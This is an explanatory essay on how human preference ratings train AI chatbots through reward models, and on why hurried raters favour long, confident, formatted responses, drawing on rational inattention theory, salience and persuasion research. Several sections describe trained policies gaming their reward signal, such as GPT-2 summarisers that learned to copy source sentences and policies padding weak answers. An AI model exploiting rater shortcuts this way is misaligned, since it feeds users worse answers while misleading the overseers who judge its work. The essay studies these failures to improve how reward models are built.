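# Limited Rater Attention and the Preference for Long, Confident and Well-Formatted AI Responses

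## How ratings become training signals, and why surface features matter

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human judgments. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. This is called a pairwise comparison, and tens of thousands of them can go into shaping how a single model writes. Raters tend to prefer responses that are longer, sound more certain, or have headings and lists. These are surface features, meaning a rater can see them without checking whether the response is right. Raters are also often short of time, so it is hard to tell whether this preference is the best judgment a busy person can make or an error that the model then learns.

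*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares people's ratings of AI responses to the same prompt, controlling for which model wrote each response and where it appeared. Length had the strongest association with the ratings. A response one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, while lists and headings were associated with a gain of 1.93 points and refusals or disclaimers with a loss of 2.14. Participants had also reported what they valued in a response, but the survey did not ask about length.

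### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) presents as a way to train for goals that are hard to write down. One of its examples is a user panicking about a presentation the next day. There is no formula for the best reply to that user, but most people could say which of two replies they would prefer. Developers now use other methods as well, and where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, they reward correct answers directly. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and qualities that are hard to quantify. So human comparisons matter most where raters' judgments can't be checked against a known correct answer.

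The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how the team used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. Ranking was a quick way to collect pairwise comparisons, since a ranking of four responses contains six and a ranking of nine contains 36.

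The team fitted a reward model to the comparisons. The reward model is a language model altered to take in a prompt and a response and output a single score. The last step produces the policy, the model that users will talk to. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Raters don't read any responses at this stage, so the policy's only training signals are the reward model's scores, which reflect whatever it learned from the raters, good or bad, and a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

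Raters preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues list "long hedging answers to simple questions" among InstructGPT's remaining faults.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

Fitting a reward model takes an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

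P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability that a rater chooses response A over response B depends only on the gap between their scores. If the gap is 0, each response is equally likely to be chosen. Raters choose the higher-scored response about 73% of the time when the gap is 1, about 88% when it is 2, and about 95% when it is 3. The gap equals the log-odds of the choice, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of choosing A and the probability of choosing B. If raters choose A 73% of the time, that ratio is about 2.7, and its natural logarithm is about 1.

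Training uses the formula to infer scores from the raters' choices. For each choice, the reward model receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to that choice. At a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked the higher-scored response and 1.31 if the rater picked the other. When 73 raters in 100 choose A, the total penalty is lowest when A scores about 1 point higher than the other response, so training moves the scores toward that gap.

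However, few pairs of responses get a hundred raters, so the reward model has to generalise across pairs from whatever the winning responses have in common. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which collects published evidence on this, reports that longer responses are over-represented among the winners in preference datasets. A reward model can therefore reduce its training loss by giving longer responses higher scores.

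The Bradley-Terry formula treats every choice as a noisy reading of one underlying value. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) points out that when raters split evenly, the formula gives the two responses nearly equal value, even if one is much better and the raters failed to notice. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair had the same gap in value and raters chose independently, that level of agreement would correspond to a gap of about 1.6. We can't tell from this rate how much of the disagreement came from close calls and how much from hurried reading. The formula also requires preferences to follow a single order, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) notes that real preferences are sometimes circular, because different attributes decide different comparisons.

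A modest preference among raters can become a large one in the policy. According to Raheja and Pochhi, the ideal policy multiplies the probability that the starting model gave to each response by e^(r/λ), where r is the response's score and λ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from that model. Suppose that two responses differ only in length and that raters choose the longer one 60% of the time. The score gap is then about 0.41. With λ set at 0.1, the odds of the policy producing the longer response over the shorter one increase by a factor of 58. This value of λ is only an illustration, and actual training stops short of the ideal policy.

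### The summarisers that learned to copy

The same thing happened with a different surface feature three years before InstructGPT. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried to train the language model GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Raters saw a text with four summaries and picked the best. Their instructions were to look for accuracy and coverage of the important points, and to mark down any summary containing information that was not in the source, but they did not mention copying.

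After 60,000 of these judgments, the team had what it called "smart copiers". The policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. They slightly preferred an even cruder method, copying the first three sentences of the text, which beat the trained policy on 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles. Length is very unlikely to have been the cue, since the team cut every model-written summary shown to raters to between 55 and 75 tokens (words or pieces of words).

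Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. When they checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the copying policy's were accurate on Reddit posts and 29 on news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries, which paraphrased badly. But this does not explain why raters also preferred copies to the human-written summaries. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post about the same work, the team says it disagreed with its raters and found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. It suspected that the raters wanted to work quickly and so adopted the rule of picking the summary that copied. Raters can spot copying at a glance, but they have to read the article to check whether a summary has the main point.

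Some agreement figures in the paper's appendix fit this suspicion. When picking the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, two authors agreed 61% of the time, two raters 46%, and an author and a rater 38%; random picking would give 25%. If the raters had shared the authors' preferences and merely applied them less carefully, the author–rater figure should have fallen between the other two. It did when the task was to pick the happiest continuation of a story (62% for two authors, 38% for two raters and 44% for mixed pairs). On summaries it was below both, which looks more like a habit the raters shared than random carelessness. I would not rely on this heavily, because the author–rater figures come from 100 queries and have an error of five points either way. The paper's main text also gives 46% as the author–rater figure, which contradicts the appendix.

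The 2019 team blamed the quality of its data, which it had collected with a turnaround of about half an hour, too fast to check the raters' work well. It planned to use slower batches in future. Ouyang and colleagues later trained their contractors, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. The 2019 result is a poor guide to how often raters take shortcuts today, but it shows how a rater's rule of thumb can produce a policy that does little except satisfy that rule.

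### Three readings of a preference for length

Length raises the same puzzle as copying. If raters tend to choose the longer of two responses, we can interpret this in at least three ways.

Raters may have good reason to prefer longer answers, which can contain an example, step or warning that a shorter one leaves out. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 experiment by Bu and colleagues that is consistent with this. They applied two kinds of length control, which reduce the effect of length on a reward model's scores. The adjusted models predicted raters' choices less well overall, and their failure rate more than doubled on prompts where raters favour the longer response. However, the experiment tested the models against the raters' own choices. If raters mistakenly preferred longer answers, a model without that preference would also do worse on this test.

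Another possibility is that raters with a limited attention budget (the time and effort available for one judgment) sensibly use length as a clue to quality, because they know that longer answers are usually better. *JudgmentBench* (2026) built pairs of outputs in which one was better by design. Always picking the longer output would have identified the better one in 99.3% of the pairs, while human raters identified it in 66.9%. The raters must therefore have been judging by something other than length much of the time. The link between length and quality was unusually tight in this material because both came from the same construction process, so length is unlikely to be as reliable elsewhere.

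The remaining possibility is that the rater is mistaken, because the longer response looks more thorough but is no better, or is worse. The clearest cause for concern is in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) finds that in pairwise comparisons of responses to clinical cases, the winners were systematically longer, even where they were no better on the criteria that matter for patient safety. Responses with higher Bradley-Terry scores tended to do worse on those criteria. A rater who judges by length in this setting is wrong more often than they would expect.

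The same readings apply to a confident tone and to formatting. Headings may help a reader find things, suggest that the writer was careful, or make a poor answer look better than it is. More than one reading can be true. Length might be useful in a tutorial, a fair sign of quality in a legal memo, and misleading in a clinical note.

Different rating behavior can produce the same record. Suppose again that 60 of 100 raters choose the longer response. Perhaps all of them read both carefully and the longer one is a little better. Or perhaps the two are equally good, 80 raters read them and split evenly, and the other 20 had no time and chose the longer one by default. That default may serve them well across most pairs, or it may serve them badly. In each case the record shows 60 to 40, and the Bradley-Terry formula returns the same gap of 0.41. Xing proves more generally, for a model in which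 reading closely takes raters effort, that comparisons alone do not separate what a response is worth from how closely people looked at it or from what they pick by default.

More detailed records of choices do not always help explain why longer answers are favored. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that the extra points for length grew with the length of the prompt and were larger in conversations on controversial topics. A long prompt may call for a long answer, but it may also make answers more tiring to check.

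Explaining why raters favour longer responses takes evidence beyond their choices. If the preference fades when raters get more time, they were probably using length as a stand-in for something they had been unable to check. If it persists, length may be worth having, although raters who firmly but wrongly believe that thorough answers are long could also keep favouring it. An independent measure of quality helps answer a separate question, whether relying on length leads raters towards the better response or away from it. Experiments that change a response's length but not its substance test whether length itself affects the choice, but they are hard to run cleanly. *JudgmentBench* reversed which output in a pair was longer and collected 300 new judgments from 12 returning raters. It still could not separate a bias towards length from a response to quality, because rewriting an output to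 hit a word count may change more than its length.

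## What costly attention predicts about a rater's choices

Rational inattention is an economic theory of how a person should choose when learning about the options takes effort. Applied to a rater, it gives a formula for how often someone with little time should pick the longer of two responses, and how often that pick should be wrong. Christopher Sims proposed the theory in 2003, treating attention as a communication channel with limited capacity, according to *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak, 2019). The formula for choices between separate options comes from *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015).

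### The price of information

Before reading, a rater knows which of two responses is longer but not which is better. In Matějka and McKay's model the rater decides how much to find out, what to look at, and finally which response to pick. They do this so as to maximise

expected payoff − κ × information acquired

The payoff is whatever the rater gets from choosing well, such as a bonus or the satisfaction of doing the job properly. The information cost, κ, is the effort the rater spends on each unit of information.

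The theory measures information as a reduction in uncertainty. If a rater thinks each response is equally likely to be better, their uncertainty is ln 2, or about 0.69. If they are 90% sure, it is about 0.33. Reading that takes them from the first state to the second therefore costs 0.37κ. Matějka and McKay explain this measure by imagining a person who learns by asking yes-or-no questions, each with the same fixed cost. The total cost is then proportional to the number of questions the person expects to ask.

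### Deriving the formula

Call the responses A and B, and let Δ be the payoff from picking A minus the payoff from picking B. The rater doesn't know Δ in advance. Let π be the probability that they pick A in a given situation, and let p̄ be the average of π over all situations, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is.

First, the cost has to be written in terms of choices. Matějka and McKay prove that a rater who is doing the best they can never gathers two different pieces of evidence that lead to the same pick, because telling them apart would cost effort and change nothing. The information acquired is therefore just the extent to which the pick depends on the facts:

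information = average of [π ln(π/p̄) + (1 − π) ln((1 − π)/(1 − p̄))]

If the rater picks A equally often whatever the facts, then π = p̄ everywhere and the information is zero.

Next, suppose the rater makes A slightly more likely in one situation. Per unit of probability, they gain Δ in payoff and pay an extra κ × [ln(π/p̄) − ln((1 − π)/(1 − p̄))] in effort. The change also moves the average p̄, but the effects of that on the cost cancel out. At the best strategy the gain equals the cost, and rearranging gives

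ln(π/(1 − π)) = ln(p̄/(1 − p̄)) + Δ/κ

The left side is the log-odds of picking A. The first term on the right is the default term, η, and 1/κ is the attention multiplier, β. This is the generalised logit, which Xing uses in this form for comparisons of AI responses. When reading takes little effort, β is large and real differences in payoff dominate the choice. As the effort rises, β shrinks and the default matters more.

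The default comes from what the rater believes before reading. The overall rate at which they pick A, p̄, depends on their expectations about A and on κ, but not on how good this particular response A is. Matějka and McKay treat these expectations as representing the immediately apparent characteristics of the options, which for a rater are the surface features. If nothing visible separates the two responses, p̄ is one half, η is zero, and the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula, with each score equal to the payoff divided by κ.

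A rater's default may also reflect order, format and salience, which Xing includes in η and which may have nothing to do with the rater's beliefs. Finding a default in the data therefore does not show that the rater chose it sensibly. The exact formula depends on measuring information as Sims did. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that other measures of information cost lead to other choice formulas.

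### A pool where the longer response is usually better

Suppose, for illustration, that the longer response is better in 65% of pairs and the rater knows this. A right choice is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and κ is 1.

For the longer response, Δ is 1 when it is better and −1 when it is worse. Combining the formula with Bayes' rule shows that each response is e (about 2.7) times as likely to be the better one when the rater picks it as when they pick the other. Only one pair of probabilities satisfies this for both responses. The longer response is better in e/(1 + e), or 73.1%, of the cases where the rater picks it, and in 26.9% of the cases where they pick the shorter one. The rater is therefore right 73.1% of the time, whichever response they pick.

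These two figures have to average out to the 65% that the rater started with:

0.731 × p̄ + 0.269 × (1 − p̄) = 0.65

This gives p̄ = 0.825, so the rater picks the longer response about 82% of the time. The default η is ln(0.825/0.175), or 1.55. When the longer response is better, the log-odds of picking it are 1.55 + 1 = 2.55, which is a probability of 93%. When the shorter one is better, the log-odds are 1.55 − 1 = 0.55, and the rater still picks the longer one 63% of the time.

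Weighting 93% and 63% by how often each case occurs gives 0.65 × 0.927 + 0.35 × 0.634 = 0.825, which matches the overall rate above. The share of right answers is 0.65 × 0.927 + 0.35 × 0.366 = 0.731.

When the shorter response is better, this rater is wrong more often than right, yet economists would call their strategy constrained-optimal, meaning it is the best on average after subtracting the attention it uses. Always picking the longer response takes no effort and yields 0.65 on average. The optimal strategy yields 0.731 and uses 0.065 units of information, for a net 0.666. Reading until they were certain would yield 1 but use 0.647 units, for a net 0.353.

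Knowing about length lets this rater read less but does not make them more accurate. With κ at 1 and no visible clue, they would also be right 73.1% of the time, but they would need 0.111 units of information instead of 0.065.

Here is the same calculation for other values of κ:

| Information cost κ | Picks the longer response | Is right | Picks the longer when the shorter is better |
|---|---|---|---|
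| 0 | 65% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 88% | 24% |
| 1 | 82% | 73% | 63% |
| 1.4 | 94% | 67% | 88% |
| 1.62 or more | 100% | 65% | 100% |

As κ rises, the rater settles for less certainty before choosing. When κ reaches about 1.62 (1 divided by the natural logarithm of 0.65/0.35), the rater is willing to choose at 65% certainty, which they already have before reading. Above that value, they don't read the responses and always pick the longer one.

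### When the rule goes out of date

The rater's strategy works well only if they are right about how often the longer response is better. Suppose developers train a policy on these choices. Training rewards length, so the policy starts to pad weak answers as readily as strong ones, until the longer response is better in only 50% of pairs. If the rater keeps choosing as before, they are right in 93% of the pairs where the longer response is better and 37% of the pairs where it is worse. Their overall accuracy falls from 73% to 65%.

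A rater who knew about the change could get back to 73% accuracy by reading more. Without feedback, they would have little reason to suspect it. The share of pairs in which they pick the longer response would fall only from 82% to 78%, so a developer watching only that figure would also see little sign of the change. If further padding made longer responses worse on average, the old strategy would do worse than a coin toss once the longer response was better in fewer than 24% of pairs.

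In rational inattention, a person can allocate attention as well as possible given their beliefs and still choose badly because a belief is false. The rater's only mistake in this example is a false belief about the pool. If they learned about the change, they would have good reason to read more.

### Attention that nobody chose

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022), in *Salience*, agree that people sometimes direct attention according to their goals, but argue that much of it is drawn involuntarily. For example, a red jacket among black tuxedos catches the eye of someone who is only looking for a drink. They call this bottom-up attention and identify three things that attract it: contrast with the surroundings, surprise relative to memory, and prominence.

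In a salience model of choice, an option's value is the sum of its attributes, each multiplied by a weight. People give more weight to attributes that stand out than they would on reflection, and less weight to those that don't. The model's examples are mostly about shopping, but the idea applies easily to raters. A rater may care about both thoroughness and accuracy, but the thoroughness of a long response with headings is visible at a glance, while an error in the fourth paragraph may not stand out.

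In the experiments behind the theory, people searching for a red T among blue Ls found it quickly, however many Ls there were. When the other letters included blue Ts and red Ls, people had to check the letters one by one. Noticing a bold heading is probably more like the first search, and finding a wrong drug dose in a paragraph of plausible text is more like the second.

The model of contrast makes a more specific prediction. An attribute stands out more when it is further from the average of the options on offer, and a given difference stands out less when the values being compared are larger. The length of a 200-word response should therefore stand out next to a 100-word one, while the length of a 1,100-word response should hardly stand out next to a 1,000-word one, even though the gap is 100 words in both cases. Under costly attention, the size of the gap matters only through what the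 rater infers from it about quality.

Bordalo and colleagues accept that salience does not always capture attention. Practice can reduce distraction, as when an experienced driver ignores a person who suddenly appears on the pavement, and an absorbing task can shut out things that would otherwise stand out. They mention attempts to explain mental shortcuts such as reliance on salience as efficient in the long run, but think it remains to be seen whether these explanations can account for contrast, surprise and prominence together. If they can, salience and costly attention may be less opposed than they look.

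### Readers who count the arguments

Psychologists studied a similar problem in persuasion decades earlier. Petty and Cacioppo's book *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* describes two routes by which a message can change someone's mind. On the central route, people weigh the arguments. On the peripheral route, they respond to simple cues, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. Cues matter more when people have less motivation or ability to think about the content.

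In 1984 the same two psychologists compared messages containing nine arguments with messages containing three. *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) reports that readers who were apparently relying on simple rules agreed more with the nine-argument messages. For readers involved in the issue, whether extra arguments helped depended on how good they were. The readers relying on simple rules resemble a rater who sees many bullet points and does not check whether any of them is correct.

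Wood and colleagues varied length directly in a related experiment. They had 120 students read an interview in which a graduate student argued against preserving the environment. Everyone read three arguments, some strong and some weak, in versions averaging about 160 or about 80 words per argument. The long and short versions made essentially the same points. The researchers had already measured how many relevant facts and experiences each student could list. Among the 39 students who listed the fewest, the long versions shifted opinion further than the short ones, by 1.3 points on a 15-point scale for strong arguments and 1.7 for weak ones. Length made no significant difference to the others.

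This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The test of whether length affected the groups differently (the interaction between length and knowledge) was not significant (p < 0.17). The researchers could also only measure knowledge, not assign it, so the students who listed few facts may have differed in other ways.

Other results are mixed. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes an experiment that also compared nine arguments with three, and raised involvement by letting students vote on their final exam questions. Neither the number of arguments nor involvement had a significant effect. The proposed explanation is that mentioning the exam made everybody diligent. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found that six arguments persuaded more than two, but only among involved readers. Uninvolved readers relied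 on a different cue, the writer's likeability. Inattentive people do seem to rely on cues, but the evidence does not show that the cue is always the number of arguments.

Petty and Cacioppo's two-route account is close to costly attention. They assume that people want to hold correct opinions, and they quote an earlier paper's remark that it may be irrational to scrutinise every message one receives. But their account also allows people to rely on worthless cues, as when an unprepared student picks exam answers by rules such as "'a' is seldom the correct answer". A rationally inattentive rater uses length only as far as they believe it predicts quality. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, reject the split between the two routes. If they are right, length is one more piece of evidence that readers can use well or badly, and the difference from costly attention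 is even smaller.

### How to tell the accounts apart

Ordinary choice data don't separate what people want from what they noticed, as Caplin (2016) notes in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*. An experimenter who also knows which response in each pair is better can test for rational inattention in general. Caplin and Dean (2015) give such a test, which assumes very little about the cost of information. It checks whether there is any payoff function and information cost under which the person chooses well given what they have learned and also learns the right amount. Hoiles and colleagues built on this work to test groups of YouTube users, treating the number of views as the underlying fact and comments and likes as the choice, and found that most groups passed.

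I would not conclude much about raters from that. The analysts were free to choose whatever payoffs and costs fit the behaviour, and a group of viewers deciding whether to comment is very different from a rater judging two answers. A rater who enjoyed long answers could also pass a test that let the analyst choose the payoffs. It is more useful to assume that the rater's payoff comes from picking the better response, and then derive how reliance on length should change.

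### More time or higher stakes

If raters rely on length because reading takes effort, they should rely on it less when reading takes less effort or a right choice is worth more. Matějka and McKay show that multiplying all the payoffs by a number has the same effect as dividing κ by that number. In the example above, doubling the reward for a right choice is like cutting κ from 1 to 0.5. The rater then picks the longer response in 24% of the pairs where it is worse, down from 63%.

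The overall preference for longer responses falls only from 82% to 70%, because the longer response is better in 65% of pairs. Comparing the 70% with a baseline of 50% would therefore greatly overstate the remaining bias. A better measure is how often raters pick the longer response when it is worse.

A null result is harder to interpret. If κ is 4, doubling the reward is like cutting κ to 2, which is still too high for reading to be worthwhile, so the rater would keep picking the longer response every time. In Sims's original version, which has a fixed capacity for information, a rater who already uses every minute they have cannot respond to a bonus by reading more, but could respond to being given more minutes. More minutes have no effect on a rater who is paid by the task and already finishes early.

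The two-route account predicts much the same thing. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) found that argument quality drove people's opinions when the topic mattered to them personally, and the source's expertise drove their opinions when it did not. So a fall in reliance on length would not tell us whether raters were optimising or switching from a crude rule to careful thought. It would count somewhat against salience, since Bordalo and colleagues argue that salient features sometimes override people's goals "even in important decisions". But it could not rule salience out, because they accept that the reverse can happen when a task is absorbing.

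### Pools where length means more or less

A rater who uses length as a clue should rely on it more when it predicts quality better. In the example, with κ at 1, the rater's overall rate of picking the longer response is (share of pairs where the longer is better − 0.269)/0.462. If the longer response is better in 50% of pairs, they pick it 50% of the time. At 60% they pick it 72% of the time, and from about 73% upward they stop reading and always pick it. If the longer response is better in only 40% of pairs, they should pick it 28% of the time.

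This prediction does much more to distinguish costly attention from other explanations. Salience depends on how the two responses look next to each other, so a rater whose attention is captured should react to a 100-word gap in the same way whether or not length predicts quality in that pool. So should a rater following a general rule that long means strong, at least at first, because they learned the rule elsewhere. Wood and colleagues suggest that people learn it from experience, if the strong arguments they have met tended to be longer and more detailed.

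Raters may not know what kind of pool they are judging. In *JudgmentBench*, the longer output was almost always the better one, so a rater who knew that and had a κ of 1 would have picked it every time. The human raters picked it far less often. They may never have discovered how reliable length was, or they may not have used length in the way the theory describes. A fair test would first let raters learn about their pool by judging some pairs and then seeing the right answers. It would assign different groups to pools where length is a good, poor or misleading clue.

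### Learning that length no longer helps

The clearest difference should appear when a clue stops working and raters find out. Suppose the rater whose accuracy fell to 65% because the policy had learned to pad its answers now learns that length is uninformative. Their default should drop to zero, and they should read more, taking in 0.111 units of information per pair, up 70% from 0.065. Their accuracy should then recover to 73%.

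If length captures raters' attention, knowing that it is uninformative should help less, because the longer response still stands out. Their preference for it should fade with practice rather than as soon as they are told. Raters who have always treated length as a sign of quality may also be slow to change, particularly if they apply that rule without thinking. A rater who can correctly state that length is uninformative, has time to read, and still picks longer responses when they are worse is not making a constrained-optimal judgment.

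Telling raters that length doesn't matter is a risky way to run this test, because they may take it as a hint to pick the shorter response. That would remove the preference for length without making them better at judging responses. Showing them the correct answer after each judgment is safer. The experimenter should record accuracy and reading time as well as choices, because a rater who overcorrects will start to misjudge pairs where the longer response is better, and won't necessarily read any more than before.

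## What a reward model can recover from inattentive choices

A developer training a reward model usually has only the raters' choices, whereas an experimenter can also time raters, raise their pay or show them the right answers. Xing's *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, from July 2026, works out how much a developer can learn from those choices about the value of the responses when raters' attention is limited and uneven.

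Xing's model of a choice between responses A and B is

log-odds of choosing A = η + β × (R(A) − R(B))

R(A) is the deliberative value of A, meaning how good a rater would judge A to be after considering everything relevant. As in the generalised logit, β is the attention multiplier and η is the default term, which here is the rater's lean towards A.

Rational inattention motivated this formula, but Xing does not derive it from the theory. Xing lets η take any value and β any non-negative value, rather than tying β to the information cost and η to the rater's beliefs. Both can change from one comparison to the next, even between pairs of responses to the same prompt. A low β might mean that the rater was rushed or did not know the subject. With this much freedom, some combination of η and β fits any set of choices. The model is therefore useful for working out what happens if attention varies,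 but a good fit is not evidence that attention did vary.

### Close calls and hidden differences

Suppose two responses explain a tax rule correctly and one has a slightly clearer example. The difference in value is 0.1, and raters see it easily, so β is 2. In a second pair, one response relies on a repealed rule. The difference in value is 2, but hardly any raters look it up, so β is 0.1. The log-odds are 0.2 in both cases, and about 55% of raters choose the better response.

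The first comparison is hard because the responses are close in quality, and the second is hard because the difference is hard to notice. The Bradley-Terry formula gives both pairs a score gap of 0.2, although the real difference is 0.1 for the clearer example and 2 for the repealed rule. Training on these scores therefore penalizes a policy as much for giving a slightly weaker example as for relying on obsolete law.

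Xing advises particular suspicion of near-even splits on pairs that matter for safety, where hidden differences are most plausible.

### Steady inattention and steady leans

Low attention does little damage if it is equally low for all comparisons. When β is constant across them and η is zero, the log-odds equal βR(A) − βR(B), so the reward model learns the true values multiplied by β. This preserves the ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps. Halving β has the same effect on the ideal policy as doubling the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the developer can compensate by weakening the penalty.

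A consistent lean does more harm. Suppose that the shorter of two responses is better by 0.5, that raters lean towards the longer one by 0.8, and that β is 1. The log-odds of choosing the longer response are 0.8 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.3, so about 57% of raters choose it, and the reward model scores it 0.3 above the better response. The lean might serve raters well across all the pairs they see, but the reward model still ranks this pair wrongly. If β were above 1.6, the shorter response would score higher, because 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, but its lead would still be too small.

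If each response's length adds a fixed amount to its appeal, the Bradley-Terry formula fits inattentive choices perfectly, and each response's score is β times its value plus the amount for length. Therefore, no check of how well the scores fit the choices would reveal the length bias.

Some leans can be detected from raters' choices. Suppose short, medium and long responses have equal value, and raters lean by 0.8 towards the longer response in any pair, however large the difference in length. Scores that match the leans from short to medium and from medium to long must put the long response 1.6 above the short one. But raters lean by only 0.8 between those two, so no set of scores can reproduce all three results.

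### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Xing states that, in general, scores can reproduce a set of log-odds exactly only if the log-odds add up along every chain, so that the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C equal those of A over C. Attention that varies between pairs usually breaks this condition, and the fitted ranking can then be wrong even if most raters choose correctly on every pair.

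In Xing's example, three responses have deliberative values of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Raters have no leans. They easily notice the difference between B and C but mostly miss A's advantage over the other two. This could happen if B includes a step that C visibly lacks, while A is better because of careful reasoning that raters would have to check. The table uses one of the scales for which Xing reports the reversal. Its last column comes from a Bradley-Terry fit with equal numbers of judgments on each pair.

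| Pair | Difference in value | β | Log-odds | Raters choosing the better response | Share the fitted scores imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The reward model ranks B first, although A is the best response and 60% of raters prefer A to B.

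The best Bradley-Terry fit matches each response's total number of wins. With 100 judgments per pair, A wins 60 times against B and 60 against C, a total of 120. B wins 40 times against A and 88 against C, a total of 128. The fit ranks B above A because raters could easily see that B was better than C.

The same thing happens with other causes of misfit. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was or which criterion they applied. They prove that if every pair is equally likely to come up, the fitted scores rank options by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average chance of beating the others. Borda count can reject an option that beats every other option head to head (*Open Problems in Differentiable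 Social Choice*, 2026), as it does with Response A.

The ranking also depends on which pairs the developer collects. If raters judged A against B 150 times and the other pairs 100 times each, the fit would put A first, even though nobody's preferences had changed. Xing shows that for small log-odds the fitted scores are a compromise between the pairs, weighted by how often raters judged each one. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves a similar result without assuming anything about attention: Bradley-Terry training finds the scores whose predicted choices are closest to the real ones, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often they appear. Collecting more judgments in the same proportions would make the fitted scores more precise but would not correct the ranking.

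The example proves that a reversal can happen, not that it is common. With these values and small log-odds, B overtakes A only if the multiplier β for B against C is more than twice the sum of the other two. If those two were equal, raters would have to be more than four times as sensitive to the difference between B and C as to A's advantages over B and C.

### Many explanations for the same choices

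A better formula cannot solve the whole problem, because different gaps in quality can produce the same choices. Suppose 60% of raters choose A over B, so the log-odds are about 0.4. A could be better by 0.4, with β at 1 and no lean. A could also be better by 4, with β at 0.1 and no lean. Or B could be better by 1, with β at 0.5 and raters leaning towards A by 0.9.

Xing proves that this holds for any set of comparisons. Whatever values we assign to the responses, and whatever multipliers we pick, some set of leans reproduces the choices exactly. Economists call this non-identification. With more judgments, we could estimate the log-odds of 0.4 more precisely, but we still couldn't determine how they divide between value, attention and defaults. A larger reward model would not resolve this ambiguity.

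If raters have no leans, the majority on each pair shows which response is better, but not by how much. In the three-response example, a developer who knew that raters had no leans could ignore the fitted scores and read the correct ranking from the majorities. But few real pairs get enough raters for that, and a developer can't assume that raters have no lean towards length when that is the question being studied.

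Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a broader version of this result. They consider an observer who sees everything a person does and tries to infer both what the person wants and how well they pursue it. Any set of wants fits the behaviour if we suppose the right kind of irrationality. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because a person who wants something and pursues it sensibly is about as simple to describe as one who wants the opposite and systematically does the worst thing by their own standards. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about rationality that observation cannot supply. Xing makes one such assumption by requiring β to be non-negative, which rules out raters who respond to quality by choosing the worse response, but this is not enough when the leans are left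 free.

Extra information can settle some of what comparisons leave open. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a related model in which each response has an average value and a spread around it. Comparisons alone cannot determine both, so the paper adds two fixed thresholds and uses the probability that a response's value exceeds each one, which gives two equations for the two unknowns. This would not remove a preference for length if the people making the threshold judgments shared it.

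Economists also use changes in people's circumstances to separate preferences from inattention. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (Wang, 2026) studies workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks, who decide whether to take a job without knowing how hard it will be for them. Pay changes what a job is worth to the worker, and the clarity of the description changes how hard the job is to judge. Wang first holds clarity fixed and uses the share of workers who accept at different pay levels to find the distribution of the lowest pay workers would accept. Comparing these distributions between clear and unclear descriptions then separates the effort of learning about a job from what workers want.

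The estimates suggest that attention matters a great deal in that market. The average probability of taking a task is 2.6% at the estimated information costs, but it would rise to 8.9% if those costs were halved and to 12.9% if workers were fully informed. It would therefore be a serious mistake to read the low take-up as a dislike of the jobs.

The nearest equivalent for raters would be a small, known bonus for picking a particular response, which the developer would vary independently of how easy the responses are to check. The bonus would distort raters' choices, so it would suit a small calibration study better than the main training data.

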